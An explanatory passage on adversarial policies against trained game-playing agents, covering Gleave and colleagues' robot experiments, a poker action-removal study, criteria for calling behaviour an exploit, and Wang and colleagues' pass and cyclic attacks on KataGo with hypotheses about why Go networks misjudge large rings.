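If low skill doesn't explain these failures, a simpler explanation may be that trained agents fail at anything they haven't seen before. If so, any opponent that behaves strangely enough might win, and training an adversary would take more effort than needed to find one. A robot that twitches at random should do about as well as a trained adversary.

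### Opponents that do nothing or move at random

Gleave and colleagues tested this by replacing the adversary with each of two untrained opponents: one that takes random actions, and one they call lifeless, which applies no force at any joint. Both are off-distribution, meaning unlike what the victim met in training. In You Shall Not Pass and the sumo games, these opponents won less than 1% of the time.

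Comparing a trained adversary with a lifeless opponent is much fairer in You Shall Not Pass than in humanoid wrestling, where it proves little because a limp humanoid falls over and loses. A blocker can win from the floor, and both the lifeless blocker and the trained adversary end up there. The runner gets past the lifeless blocker more than 99% of the time but usually loses to the adversary, so the result depends on how the adversary lies on the floor.

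In Kick and Defend, by contrast, the random and lifeless goalies won 30% to 50% of games, which suggests that unfamiliar behaviour alone is often enough to beat the kicker. Some of those wins may not be due even to unfamiliarity, since the kicker might sometimes miss an empty goal. Training still adds a lot, since the adversarial goalie won 93% of games against one kicker, at least 43 percentage points more than the untrained goalies.

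Gleave and colleagues conclude that most of their victims cope with off-distribution opponents that nobody has optimised to beat them. This is a fair conclusion for the runner, but it somewhat overstates how well the kickers cope.

Random baselines matter even more in team games. *Adversarial Minority Influence*, an earlier attack, takes over one member of a cooperating team. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* argues that the team may fail simply because it has lost an ally, and reports that making one member act at random is enough to raise the failure rate sharply.

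The same question arises for that paper's own attack, in which neutral bystanders disrupt a team in the strategy game StarCraft II. On a map with eight marines a side, bystanders trained with the paper's reward cut the victims' win rate by 80%, compared with only 20% for bystanders trained with an older reward. The presence of bystanders therefore probably explains little of the damage. On a harder map, both kinds of bystander cut the win rate by 90%, so the comparison there can't show that the paper's reward mattered.

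### Blindfolding the victim

In a second experiment, Gleave and colleagues tested how the adversary's body makes the runner fall. They built a "masked" runner with the same network as the normal one, but replaced the opponent's joint positions in its input with fixed values from a typical starting position, so it cannot see its opponent. The masked runner still senses its own joints and any forces on them, so it would detect a collision.

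| Runner | Loses to an ordinary blocker | Loses to the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 47% | 86% |
| Masked | 78% | 1% |

Blindfolding the runner, so that it no longer receives the adversary's position, almost eliminates the adversary's wins. The experimenters changed only what the runner sees of its opponent, so the runner's falls must come from its response to that sight. If the adversary won by getting in the way, a blindfold wouldn't help the runner and would probably do harm, as it does against the ordinary blocker, which the runner needs to see to dodge. The same network reaches the line 99% of the time when blindfolded, so it was able to do so all along.

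Extra information, such as an opponent's position, can't hurt an ideal reasoner on average, because the reasoner can always ignore what is useless. Gleave and colleagues cite this result from the statistician I. J. Good. The runner, however, has learned to react to its opponent's position and can't reliably tell when to stop reacting.

The four matchups also form a cycle. The adversary beats the normal runner, the normal runner narrowly beats the ordinary blocker, the ordinary blocker beats the masked runner, and the masked runner beats the adversary. Which runner does better depends on the blocker it faces, which is why Gleave compared the results to rock-paper-scissors. The other robot games show a similar pattern, though less clearly.

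Refuting the idea that the victim fails at anything unfamiliar takes both the masking result and the lifeless blocker, a strange sight that the runner handles easily. Masking alone isn't enough, because a runner that fell over at every strange sight would also recover once its view of the opponent was masked. The masked view is itself a little strange, because the opponent appears frozen at its starting position for the whole game, but the runner copes with it when facing the adversary.

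### Activity inside the victim's network

The argument so far has a gap, because the victims probably met clumsy opponents early in their own training, and random behaviour may therefore be less unfamiliar to them than the adversary's. Gleave and colleagues examined this by recording activity inside the victim's network.

At each time step, two layers of the network produce 64 numbers each, called activations. Together they make a list x of 128 numbers, which acts as a snapshot of how the network is processing the situation. The researchers collected snapshots over 20,000 time steps against each opponent. They then fitted a Gaussian mixture model to the snapshots from games against one ordinary opponent. The model describes the typical snapshots as a set of overlapping clouds:

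p(x) = w₁ · N(x; μ₁, Σ₁) + ... + w₂₀ · N(x; μ₂₀, Σ₂₀).

Each N is a bell-shaped cloud centred at μ, with its shape given by Σ, and the weights w add up to 1. A snapshot near the middle of a cloud with a large weight gets a high p(x), and one far from every cloud gets a very low p(x). The researchers tried between 5 and 80 clouds and settled on 20, which generally gave the best fit to held-out data. They compared opponents by the logarithm of p(x), where a lower score means less typical activity.

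Suppose there is only one activation, and its normal values form two equally weighted clouds centred at 0 and 4, each with a standard deviation of 1. An activation of 0.5 gets a log score of about −1.7, which is typical. Activations of 8 and −4 both get about −9.6, because each is four units from the nearest centre. One of them might make a robot fall while the other did nothing. The score can't distinguish them, since it measures how rare an activation is, not what it does.

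In the robot experiments, the victim's network activity was least typical against the adversary, but it was only slightly more typical against the random opponent. Random behaviour was therefore also unfamiliar to the victim. Yet in You Shall Not Pass, the adversary won 86% of games and the random opponent won less than 1%, so unfamiliarity alone is not enough to win.

The score is even less useful in Sumo Humans, where ordinary opponents that the model had not been fitted to looked as untypical as random play. In the other games, such opponents looked almost as typical as the one the model had been fitted to. In Sumo Humans, a monitor that raised an alarm at every low score would flag competent wrestlers as well as flailing ones.

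The researchers also plotted the activations with t-SNE, which places high-dimensional points on a flat picture while trying to keep close neighbours together. For one of the kickers, the adversary, the random goalie and an ordinary goalie produced clearly separate groups of points. The adversary's points were the most spread out, followed by the random goalie's. This suggests that the adversary and random behaviour push the network into different unusual states, a difference that a single rarity score does not capture. The spread is weaker evidence than the separation, because t-SNE distorts distances and the team chose the setting that gave the clearest picture.

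Random play is also not the most unfamiliar play possible. Gleave and colleagues did not train an opponent to seek out unfamiliar situations, which would have made the test more direct. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) makes such a comparison using networks that predict chess moves. One attacker targets only unfamiliarity, by always playing the legal move to which the network assigns the lowest probability. Another targets the error itself and plays the legal move after which the network is most likely to answer with an illegal one. The difference between their results shows how much targeting the error adds.

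### Hand-written odd play in Go

A Go player can be strange without any training at all. Wang and colleagues wrote four simple strategies, partly inspired by how their trained adversary behaved, and played them against KataGo:

| Strategy | How it chooses a move |
|---|---|
| Random | Any legal move, with equal probability |
| Edge | A random legal move in the outermost ring of the board that still has room |
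| Spiral | Like Edge, but in a fixed anticlockwise order |
| Mirror | The opponent's last move, reflected across the diagonal |

Two passes in a row end a game of Go. Each strategy passes if KataGo has just passed and a second pass would win the game. This lets it exploit the same weakness as the first learned attack, which lures KataGo into passing while KataGo is behind on points.

Simple, odd strategies worked surprisingly well against KataGo without search. An older network, from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training, lost every game to the Random and Edge strategies. Against the strongest network, Edge did best of the four strategies and won 45% of its games as White. These results are evidence for the unfamiliarity explanation. Wang and colleagues conjecture that KataGo misjudges games against the pass attack because those games differ so much from its self-play games.

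Unfamiliarity can't be the whole story, however, because the learned attack and the hand-written ones succeed against different networks:

| Attack on KataGo without search | Wins against the older network | Wins against the strongest network |
|---|---|---|
| Random and Edge | 100% | 45% at most |
| Learned pass attack | About 22% | 99.9% |

The trained adversary does worse than random play against the older KataGo network, but far better than random play against the strongest one. If KataGo failed whenever a game looked odd, an adversary that plays this oddly should have easily beaten the older network too. Earlier in its training, the adversary beat that network more than 90% of the time, but it lost this ability as it adapted to the newer one.

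The learned attack also wins by larger margins than the hand-written strategies. White gets extra points in Go as compensation for moving second, and most of the hand-written strategies' wins against the strongest network depended on those points. These strategies almost never won as Black. The learned attack wins with either colour, often by more than 50 points.

None of the hand-written strategies worked well once KataGo examined at least four positions before each move. The learned pass attack withstood only slightly more search. When it simulated KataGo's search, it won 88% of games with KataGo examining 8 positions per move, but only 8% with KataGo examining 16. So the pass attack, though clearly tuned to its victim, is not very different from behaviour that is merely strange.

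The second learned attack, which captures a ring-shaped group of stones, is much further from merely odd play. Wang and colleagues trained it against a version of KataGo with a hand-written rule against passing too early. None of the simple strategies worked well against that version, even when it played without search, although Mirror won very occasionally. The learned attack won all 1,048 games against KataGo without search and 95.7% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits. This is the best evidence in Go that training found a weakness that odd play alone does not expose, because the same version of KataGo could handle several kinds of odd play.

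### Taking away a poker player's options

In all these comparisons, the other opponents differ from the trained adversary in many ways at once. *When Actions Disappear* (Kujur, 2026) reports a poker experiment that compared targeted and random versions of the same disruption. An attacker removes some of the victim's legal actions, such as raising, before the victim chooses. The victim doesn't know about the attacker and always keeps at least one action.

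The main game is Leduc poker, a miniature form of poker with six cards and two rounds of betting. Kujur also built larger versions with up to 40 cards. The attacker learns which action to remove in each situation, where a situation is everything the victim knows when it has to act. The table gives the victim's average winnings per hand.

| Situations the victim can face | No removal | Random removal | Learned removal | Learned ÷ random |
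|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 50 | −0.10 | −1.17 | −2.57 | 2.2 |
| 389 | −0.15 | −0.60 | −2.74 | 4.6 |
| 1,496 | −0.18 | −0.68 | −3.19 | 4.7 |
| 5,531 | −0.09 | −0.63 | −3.00 | 4.8 |

By this measure, targeted removal did 2.2 to 4.8 times the damage of random removal. These ratios compare total losses, which include the small loss the victim makes when nobody interferes. Subtracting that loss first gives ratios of about 2.3, 5.8, 6.0 and 5.4. The advantage of targeting then looks larger in the three bigger games, but it no longer rises steadily with the size of the game, contrary to what Kujur suggests.

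Kujur tested whether the learned attacker won this comparison by interfering in more situations, using the smallest Leduc game and a simpler victim. When random and learned removal affected the same number of situations, about 65, the victim lost 1.03 per hand under random removal and 2.32 under learned removal, so the choice of situations matters a great deal.

Kujur's analysis explains why. Removing the best action in a situation h costs the victim roughly

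ρ(h) · δ(h),

where ρ(h) is the chance that the situation comes up and δ(h) is how much worse the remaining action is. Suppose one situation arises in 10% of hands and losing the best action there costs 2 chips. Interfering with it costs the victim 0.2 chips per hand. A situation that arises in 1% of hands and costs 5 chips is worth only 0.05. Random removal spends much of its effort on situations of little value, while a trained attacker can concentrate on the expensive ones.

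Targeting helps only if the adversary has options to choose between. In Kuhn poker, an even smaller game where the victim faces six situations, learned removal caused a loss of 0.21 when limited to one situation, against 0.02 for random removal. With three situations the gap was small, and with four, random removal did more harm (0.41 against 0.28). In a simple chase game on a grid, always removing the victim's "up" move made no difference because the victim took another route. Choosing which move to remove at each position did about twice the damage of removing moves at random.

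This attacker changes the rules for one player, which no opponent can do. The victim's losses also don't necessarily reveal a flaw in it. A victim that Kujur trained from scratch under the attacker's final restrictions lost 2.71 per hand, slightly more than one that had first learned the normal game. The restrictions therefore seem to be a real handicap, which better training might not overcome. The runner's losses did reveal a flaw, because the masking experiment showed that the runner could beat the adversary once it stopped reacting to the adversary's behaviour. The poker study is good evidence that optimised interference differs from random interference, but it doesn't show how often trained agents have exploitable flaws.

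### A working test for an exploit

Behaviour can reasonably be called an exploit of a trained agent if it meets four conditions.

| Condition | How to check it | What it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| It is optimised against the victim | Compare it with random, lifeless and hand-written opponents | Failure at anything unfamiliar |
| It is repeatable | Play many games from varied starts, and train the adversary again | Luck |
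| It is specific to the victim | Play the same adversary against other capable agents | A general difficulty of the task |
| It loses to players that the victim beats | Find a third player to complete the circle | An adversary that is simply better |

The blocker in You Shall Not Pass clearly meets the conditions for an exploit. The Edge strategy won every game against the older KataGo network, but it doesn't meet the optimisation condition, because nobody tuned it to that network and random moves did just as well. The network still has a serious weakness, but a developer could find it in an afternoon without training anything. Kneeling against the second sumo wrestler may not meet the repeatability condition, because the win rate in an independent rerun was far lower than the original.

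An exploit is specific to its victim only to a degree. The ring-capturing adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman Go programs it had never trained against. Both rates are far below its results against KataGo, though even the best human players almost never beat these programs. *Observed Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) tested three simulated robots, each with a random partner and with partners trained to make it fail. Every robot did much worse with at least one of its own adversaries than with the random partner. But one robot did worse with an adversary trained against a different robot than with its own. Agents that learn in similar ways may share a flaw, so the condition should require only that an exploit's effect vary among other capable agents, not that it work on just one victim.

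The last condition is hard to apply in Go. A novice on Wang and colleagues' team beat both learned adversaries, but the adversaries planned their moves as if they were playing KataGo, and might have done better with an accurate model of their opponent. Wang and colleagues doubt this would have made much difference, because the adversaries also transfer poorly between versions of KataGo.

Outside zero-sum games, meeting the four conditions is not enough to show an exploit. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) describes "self-sabotage", in which an agent acts against its own interests in the game. An adversary rewarded only for the victim's failure can wreck a cooperative task so that no victim could do well. Even if its behaviour is optimised and repeatable, its success then reveals no flaw in the victim. In such games, a tester should also look for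 another policy that does well in the victim's place against the same adversary, as the masked runner does in You Shall Not Pass.

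## Go programs beaten by play an amateur would punish

Go is a zero-sum game, so an adversary that meets the four conditions exposes a real flaw in its victim. Wang and colleagues exposed such flaws in KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, with both their pass attack and their ring-capturing attack.

### The rules of Go

In Go, two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the crossing points of a 19-by-19 grid. Black goes first, and stones don't move once placed. Stones of one colour connected along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills the last liberty of an opponent's group captures it and takes all its stones off the board. A lone stone has four liberties in the middle of the board and two in a corner.

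A group is safe if it encloses two separate areas of empty points, called eyes, because the opponent would have to fill both at once to capture it. If it has only one small eye, the opponent can fill all the liberties outside and then play in the eye to capture the group. Players call stones "dead" when they can't escape capture against sensible play, even if they are still on the board.

A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. Under the Tromp-Taylor rules, which are standard for computer Go, each player then gets a point for each of their stones on the board and for each empty intersection that connects only to their stones. An empty area that touches both colours counts for neither player. In these experiments White also received 6.5 points, called komi, for moving second.

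### KataGo's strength with and without search

KataGo's policy head suggests moves, its value head estimates who will win, and its tree search uses both to examine possible continuations. After searching, KataGo chooses each move c with a probability proportional to

S(c)^(1/τ),

where S(c) is the number of positions the search examined after c, and τ is a setting called the temperature. Suppose the search examined 60 positions after one move, 30 after a second and 10 after a third. With τ = 1, KataGo would play the first move 60% of the time. With τ = 0.5 the formula squares the counts, which raises this to 78%. Without search, KataGo plays directly from its policy head.

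Search makes KataGo much stronger. Wang and colleagues estimated its rating on the Elo scale of a website that ranks professional players, where the top human had 3,845 points at the time.

| Positions examined per move | Estimated rating | Comparable human level |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 2,738 | A weak professional |
| 8 | 3,063 | Among the world's top 500 |
| 512 | 4,500 | More than 600 points above the best player |

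These figures come from a chain of comparisons between programs, starting with one that had beaten four top professionals. This method assumes that strength is transitive, which is false for an adversary but safer to assume for programs playing ordinary Go. A separate check gave a similar result for KataGo without search. A slightly weaker version ranked alongside the top 100 European players on the online server KGS.

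### The pass attack

Wang and colleagues trained their first adversary against KataGo playing without search, and the adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games. Its training took the equivalent of 20.4 days on a single V100, a data-centre processor. KataGo's own training took at least 15,881 such days, so the attack used about 0.13% as much compute.

In one game, the adversary plays Black and takes the bottom-right corner. It lets KataGo surround the rest of the board, then scatters weak stones inside KataGo's area. KataGo could easily capture most of them, but it passes while they are still on the board. The adversary also passes, which ends the game. The adversary scores its corner, where KataGo has no stones. KataGo scores nothing for the large empty area in the top left, because the adversary's stones border it.

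In an invented example, Black's stones and enclosed points in the corner come to 90, and Black has 10 more stones scattered elsewhere. White has 60 stones, and the other 201 points are empty and connect to both colours. If both players pass, Black scores 90 + 10 = 100 and White scores 60 + 6.5 = 66.5. If White first captures the 10 scattered stones, White owns everything outside the corner and wins by 277.5 to 90.

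In 250 analysed games between the adversary and KataGo without search, KataGo passed and lost in 247 and won the three in which it did not pass. After KataGo's final move, its value head put its chance of winning above 99.5% in every game. On average, KataGo predicted a win by 134.5 points when it was one move away from losing by 86.

A neural network could judge these positions accurately. At the same stage, the adversary's own value head estimated its chance of winning at 98.6% on average, and the adversary won 98.8% of the games. Unlike KataGo, the adversary had trained on games of this kind.

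### Does the pass attack only exploit a scoring technicality?

When people play Go, they usually agree at the end which stones are dead and remove them before counting. Under that custom, KataGo would win these games easily. *Pass attack*, a page on the researchers' website, acknowledges that KataGo's confidence is right "in a way". Some people therefore suspected that KataGo had passed as a polite human would, and had lost only because the dead stones were not removed before counting.

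Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo lost under rules it had been trained and configured to use. During training, the rules varied from game to game, and the network received them as an input. All of those rule sets score the board automatically, without requiring the players to agree on which stones are dead. The set used in the experiments was at least as common in training as any other. KataGo has optional settings that make it behave more like a human, including one that encourages it to pass when the game seems over, but the researchers had switched these off.

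The rules were also more forgiving than plain Tromp-Taylor scoring. Before counting, they removed enemy stones from any area so secure that its owner would keep it even if they passed on every later turn. KataGo passed before its area was that secure.

To test whether passing caused the losses, the researchers changed KataGo's code. The patched version can't pass while it has a legal move outside its fully secure territory. The adversary lost all 1,600 games against it. The patch barely affected KataGo's ordinary strength. The patched version won 456 of 1,000 games against the original without search, and 461 of 1,000 when both examined 2,048 positions per move. But the patch makes KataGo play on long after a game is decided, which frustrates human opponents.

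KataGo therefore did make a mistake, though the objection is partly right about how much it matters. In a game between people, the players would agree on the status of the scattered stones and White would win. A small amount of search also protects KataGo. Neither defence works against the second attack, which wins by capturing stones, and captured stones leave the board under any scoring rules.

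### The cyclic attack

Repeating the training against the patched KataGo produced the second attack and took 2,223 V100 days, or 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. Most of the extra compute went to the last stages of the curriculum, when the victim searched the most. An earlier version of the adversary, trained with only 7.6% of KataGo's training compute, was already winning 94% of its games against the patched KataGo with 4,096 visits.

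The adversary's network is far smaller than KataGo's, with 6 blocks of layers instead of 40, and uses about a fiftieth of the computation to evaluate a position.

A Go expert on the team analysed a typical game in which KataGo plays Black and examines 1,600 positions per move. The adversary's opening is so poor that KataGo's estimated chance of winning passes 90% before move 10. A strong human playing Black from that position would also have a large advantage.

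At move 20, the adversary starts to build a square of four stones in one quarter of the board. By normal standards, these stones are dead. Elsewhere it plays close to the edge, mostly on the second and third lines, and leaves the centre to KataGo. The researchers suspect that this helps later, because KataGo is then so strong in the centre that it often doesn't answer the adversary's moves there.

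From move 74, the adversary starts using its "dead" stones to surround KataGo's stones in the top left, which takes more than 100 moves. KataGo's group forms a closed ring, with the adversary's stones both inside and outside it. Such rings are very rare in normal games, and KataGo's network evaluates them poorly.

KataGo can still save the ring at move 189, and would then win by a huge margin. The researchers think even someone who had played for only a few months might find the right move. KataGo plays elsewhere and can no longer save the ring. The game continues for another 109 moves, but KataGo never recovers.

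The table shows the trained adversary's results against KataGo without the patch. The adversary used 600 visits per move throughout.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The adversary does as well against the original KataGo as against the patched version, so it isn't exploiting a side effect of the patch. The last two rates come from only 50 games each, with 95% confidence intervals of roughly 69% to 91% and 58% to 84%. The difference between those two rates could be due to chance, but the overall decline from 97.3% is too large to be.

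The adversary tends to win or lose by a large margin. *Cyclic attack*, another page on the researchers' website, lists six wins against the patched KataGo without search, by 106.5 to 137.5 points. The losses are large because the adversary has given away most of the board by the time its plan fails. Its two listed losses against KataGo with 4,096 visits were by 155.5 and 231.5 points.

The team's expert also studied ten games that the adversary lost. In all ten, the adversary had set up a ring, or a ring with one stone missing. In four, it could have captured the ring immediately or on its next turn but let KataGo save it. In the other six, KataGo broke through the encirclement. Its moves also made sense as ordinary ways to finish a game it was winning, so they don't show that KataGo had recognised the danger.

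The adversary wins only on boards of at least 12 by 12 points, which are also the sizes on which it builds rings. The pass attack works on every size the researchers tried, down to 7 by 7.

### Confident until just before the capture

For most of a typical lost game, KataGo's value head estimates its chance of winning at more than 99%. The estimate then collapses, often one move before the adversary captures the ring. In one randomly chosen game, the estimate swung wildly between moves 248 and 272 before settling on a loss.

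The adversary's estimates in the same games are less confident and change much more slowly. A person who relied on KataGo's own estimate would usually notice the trouble too late to save the ring.

### Why more search only partly helps

The adversary wins less often when KataGo searches more, perhaps because KataGo then looks far enough ahead to see the capture coming. But this doesn't prove that search helps KataGo judge rings. KataGo might just form fewer of them, and the adversary also gets worse at predicting KataGo's replies as KataGo searches more.

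To separate these explanations, the researchers took ten games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits per move. The team's expert found the last position in each game from which KataGo could still have won. The researchers then reran the search from those positions with more visits and checked whether KataGo ranked a winning move first.

| Visits | Positions where KataGo's first choice was a winning move |
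|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 of 10 |
| 5,000 | 2 of 10 |
| 50,000 | 5 of 10 |
| 100,000 | 5 of 10 |
| 250,000 | 7 of 10 |
| 500,000 | 8 of 10 |

More search helps KataGo escape once the ring is in danger, but these games came from an earlier adversary, which had trained only against opponents with up to 256 visits. The final adversary had trained against much more search, and KataGo had to see its traps further ahead. The researchers compared 25 wins by each adversary, with the final one playing against KataGo at 10 million visits. KataGo's last chance to save the game came an average of 6.4 moves before the capture against the earlier adversary and 8.4 moves before against the final one.

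Two extra moves can make a trap much harder to find. If each turn has ten plausible moves, there are a million sequences of six moves and a hundred million of eight. KataGo mainly examines the moves its network rates highly, so if the network rates the ring as safe, the search will probably spend little time on the moves that would save the ring.

The researchers also gave KataGo a billion visits on five positions from games it had lost with a million, and it still chose a losing move in all five. Even 10 million visits take more than an hour per move on high-end home hardware, so search alone is not a practical defence.

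### Losing to beginners and beating other programs

The novice who beat both adversaries was Tony Wang, one of the researchers. Wang beat the cyclic adversary by 36.5 and 65.5 points and the pass adversary by more than 250 points in both games, according to *Human games* on the project's website.

The researchers put the cyclic adversary on the KGS server for a month, where it played more than 2,300 games against the public and ranked at around 17 kyu, about the level of a novice. This is stronger evidence of how weakly it plays than a few games against one of the designers would be.

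The adversary won a few games against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo at settings where both programs probably play above human level. Leela Zero examined up to 40,000 positions per move, and ELF OpenGo ran 80,000 simulations. The adversary still used KataGo's network to predict its opponent's replies, so it often predicted these programs' moves wrongly. Its low win rates may therefore be due more to those wrong predictions than to the other programs' skill at handling rings.

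### A person learns the attack

Results from a human player support that view. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned the method by studying the adversary's games and then used it without help from a computer. The plan has three main steps:

1. Place a group of stones and get the program to surround it, forming a ring.
2. Surround the ring from outside.
3. Make the capture certain before the program defends.

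Throughout, the attacker also has to hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game.

In one game, Pelrine played White against KataGo, which used 100,000 visits per move. Pelrine had the inner group in place by move 36, and by move 95 had created a position in which KataGo's best move was to fill the gap in its own ring. Pelrine had surrounded the ring by move 122, and KataGo resigned at move 210.

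On KGS, Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a customised version of KataGo run by someone outside the team. The program was then the strongest available to play on the server. Pelrine captured the ring in the fifteenth game too, but the program had enough points elsewhere to win.

Pelrine also beat this program after giving it handicaps of three, five and nine stones. In a handicap game, the weaker player starts with extra stones on the board. Wang and colleagues say that a human professional with a nine-stone handicap would win almost every game against any opponent, human or computer.

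Pelrine won six of nine games against Leela Zero with 4,096 visits, a far higher rate than the trained adversary's 6.1%. The comparison isn't exact, because Leela Zero searched much more against the adversary. Even so, the attack seems to transfer to other programs better when a person plays it than when the trained network does, perhaps because a person can adjust the plan after an unexpected move. Others have since used the attack against several programs, including ELF OpenGo and FineArt.

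The cyclic attack follows a plan that people can understand and use. The adversary's play looks meaningless at first because it seems to waste the opening, throw away four stones and hand over the centre. Someone who knows the plan can see that the four stones are bait for the ring and that the seemingly wasted moves help close the trap. The robot goalie's wriggling may also have a structure that people could learn, but Gleave could only guess how it works.

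### Shin Jin-seo beats KataGo with ordinary Go

In July 2026, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, beat KataGo 2–1, starting each game with a two-stone handicap. The American Go teacher Nate Morse told Lantz in *go lives* that this handicap is worth about 18 points. He added that FineArt, another strong program, wins about 90% of its casual games against professionals at the same handicap.

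Shin lost the first game heavily. According to Morse, KataGo's second move was so unusual that Shin expected it to choose moves designed to exploit him instead of the best ones. He played too defensively, then had to take risks to catch up and lost a fight he started.

For the second game, Shin planned to protect his early lead. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report, says he chose a long, complicated opening sequence that filled much of the board and left KataGo less room to catch up. Morse says Shin had memorised the correct replies from studying KataGo. KataGo fought back in the middle game, but Shin won by 4.5 points after 299 moves.

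Shin won the third game against KataGo by 11.5 points. The Chinese news site 观察者网 reports in *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) that he avoided heavy fighting and concentrated on securing territory, as he had planned. The handicap gave him an 18.5-point lead and an estimated 99% chance of winning from the start.

The conditions also favoured Shin. He had five hours for each game, then 30 seconds a move, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not calculate during his turns. Morse thinks the organisers also turned down some of the settings that make KataGo play more aggressively in handicap games.

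Shin prepared partly for KataGo specifically, but his wins don't meet the conditions for an exploit. He is the best player in the world, so he doesn't beat KataGo while losing to players that KataGo beats. He won through skill at Go and a head start.

PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* calls Shin the first human to defeat KataGo, but Pelrine had beaten it earlier. Shin needed a two-stone advantage to win by ordinary play, while Pelrine used the cyclic attack to beat a version of KataGo that had a nine-stone advantage. The versions and settings differed, and KataGo's developers had begun training it against the cyclic attack well before Shin's match.

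## What the Go networks had failed to learn

KataGo's network rates a ring as safe even when a beginner could count its last few liberties and see the danger. David Wu, who created KataGo, thinks the network never learned to count liberties correctly and instead learned a simpler method that works for nearly every group in normal play but fails for large rings.

### Counting from stone to stone

KataGo's network processes the board in a series of convolutional layers. Each of these combines information only from neighbouring points, so information about one corner must pass through many layers to reach the opposite corner. In *Go has been un-solved*, an online discussion of the cyclic attack, Wu compared this to "a game of telephone", in which people whisper a message down a line.

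KataGo's inputs mark every stone whose group has exactly one, two or three liberties, according to Wu's paper *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019). The network has to compute larger liberty counts itself.

Wu suggests that the network counts a group's liberties by passing running totals along connected stones. At each stone, it takes the total arriving from one side, adds the stone's own liberties and passes the sum to the other side. It does the same in the opposite direction. The totals from all sides then add up to the group's liberties. This works for a line or any branching shape, because every path along the stones ends. In a ring, the network can keep passing the totals round and count the same liberties again.

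The following numbers are invented, purely as an illustration. A group has four sections, A to D, with 2, 1, 0 and 3 liberties, or 6 in all. If the sections form a line, C receives 2 + 1 = 3 from one side and 3 from the other and has none of its own, so the count there is 6. The count at every other section is also 6. If D connects back to A, the total travelling in one direction keeps growing:

| Section | Its own liberties | Running total, first lap | Running total, second lap |
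|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| C | 0 | 3 | 9 |
| D | 3 | 6 | 12 |

Suppose this ring is in a race with an enemy group that has 8 liberties. Neither group has eyes, they share no liberties, and each player fills one enemy liberty per turn. The ring loses even if its owner moves first, because after six moves each, its liberties are all filled and the enemy group still has two. If the ring's liberties are miscounted as 12, its owner appears able to ignore the race for four turns and still capture first, so a network relying on this count would treat a move to save the ring as unnecessary.

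To count a ring's liberties correctly, the network would have to track where each one came from, or which parts of the ring a total already included. Wu thinks this method is harder to learn and uses more of the network's capacity. Small rings, such as the stones around a one-point eye, should cause no trouble, because a few layers are enough to cover the whole shape and such rings are extremely common.

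Wu, posting as lightvector in the forum thread *Ars Technica article about go*, described a version of the method that counts eyes as well as liberties. The eye count could matter in the last moves before a capture, because miscounted liberties alone don't explain KataGo's errors there well. Once a ring is down to three liberties, the network's input gives the exact number, yet KataGo often remains confident until one move before the capture.

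Double-counted eyes might better explain some of the networks' mistakes. Two eyes make a group safe, so a network that counted a ring's one eye twice would treat the ring as impossible to capture. Pelrine deliberately gave the ring an eye in two wins over a newer KataGo network, according to *Positional adversarial training*, a page on the researchers' website. But the trained adversaries also capture rings that have no eye, which double counting can't explain.

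### How rarely large rings occur

Wu estimates that large rings occur in fewer than 0.1% of natural games, not counting those already safe for other reasons. In top professional play, a notable case comes up only every few years. Even when the simple method miscounts, the ring often survives because it has enough liberties or eyes. Self-play therefore does almost nothing to train the network in a better method.

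Wu also tried ring positions on Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, which were all trained independently of KataGo, and all three misjudged them badly. This many networks are unlikely to share the same error by chance, so the cause is probably something they have in common, such as their design or how they were trained.

Wu was more than 70% confident in the general idea that convolutional networks and a shortage of examples together produce the error, but allowed that the details of the counting method could be wrong.

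### Breaking the ring with one stone

The opening post of the *Go has been un-solved* discussion questioned whether liberty counting fully explained the failure, because KataGo can solve simpler problems in which a group has liberties inside it. Wu replied that this supports the hypothesis, because KataGo handles interior liberties well without a large ring and fails consistently with one, which suggests that the ring causes the failure.

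Wu had also tested this with edited positions in which one group surrounds another. KataGo consistently misjudges the positions where the surrounding stones connect in a closed ring. It judges the others correctly, even though the inner group is still trapped. This holds whether most of the surrounding group's liberties lie outside it or border the inner group.

Wang and colleagues ran a more controlled version of this test. They built a position by hand in which swapping the colours of a few stones closes or breaks a ring. The swap doesn't change the score, any group's liberties, which groups live or which next moves are best. Yet many versions of KataGo evaluate the two boards very differently. In a position from a real game, changing the colour of a single stone had the same effect, although it changed the score by at most one point.

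These edits are strong evidence that the ring itself causes the error, because almost nothing else about the position changes. They are weaker evidence that the network counts by going around the ring repeatedly, because a network that had learned to treat any large closed loop as safe would give the same results.

KataGo also misjudges some rings with one stone missing, which the counting hypothesis doesn't predict. A total passed strictly from stone to stone should stop at the gap. The hypothesis can still explain the error if the network, as human players often do, treats stones as connected when their owner could easily join them.

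Before the adversary turned to rings, it attacked large groups that were short of liberties. Most of those groups were not rings, and KataGo often lost by filling one of its own last two liberties to connect two groups. The network's trouble with liberties therefore extends beyond rings. But this earlier attack almost never worked against KataGo with 4,096 visits, so the errors KataGo still makes with a lot of search do seem to depend on rings.

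### Activity at layer 26

Wang and colleagues also looked inside the network. Each layer they examined has 256 channels, and each channel holds one number for every point on the board. Running the network without search, they compared these numbers between a ring position and the same position with the ring broken.

At layer 26, two or three channels changed across the whole board, and earlier layers showed no comparable change. The same channels stood out in the hand-built position and in the ones based on real games. As a control, the researchers edited a position whose ring was already broken and saw nothing unusual in these channels. When the ring was safe, the channels still changed, but less strongly.

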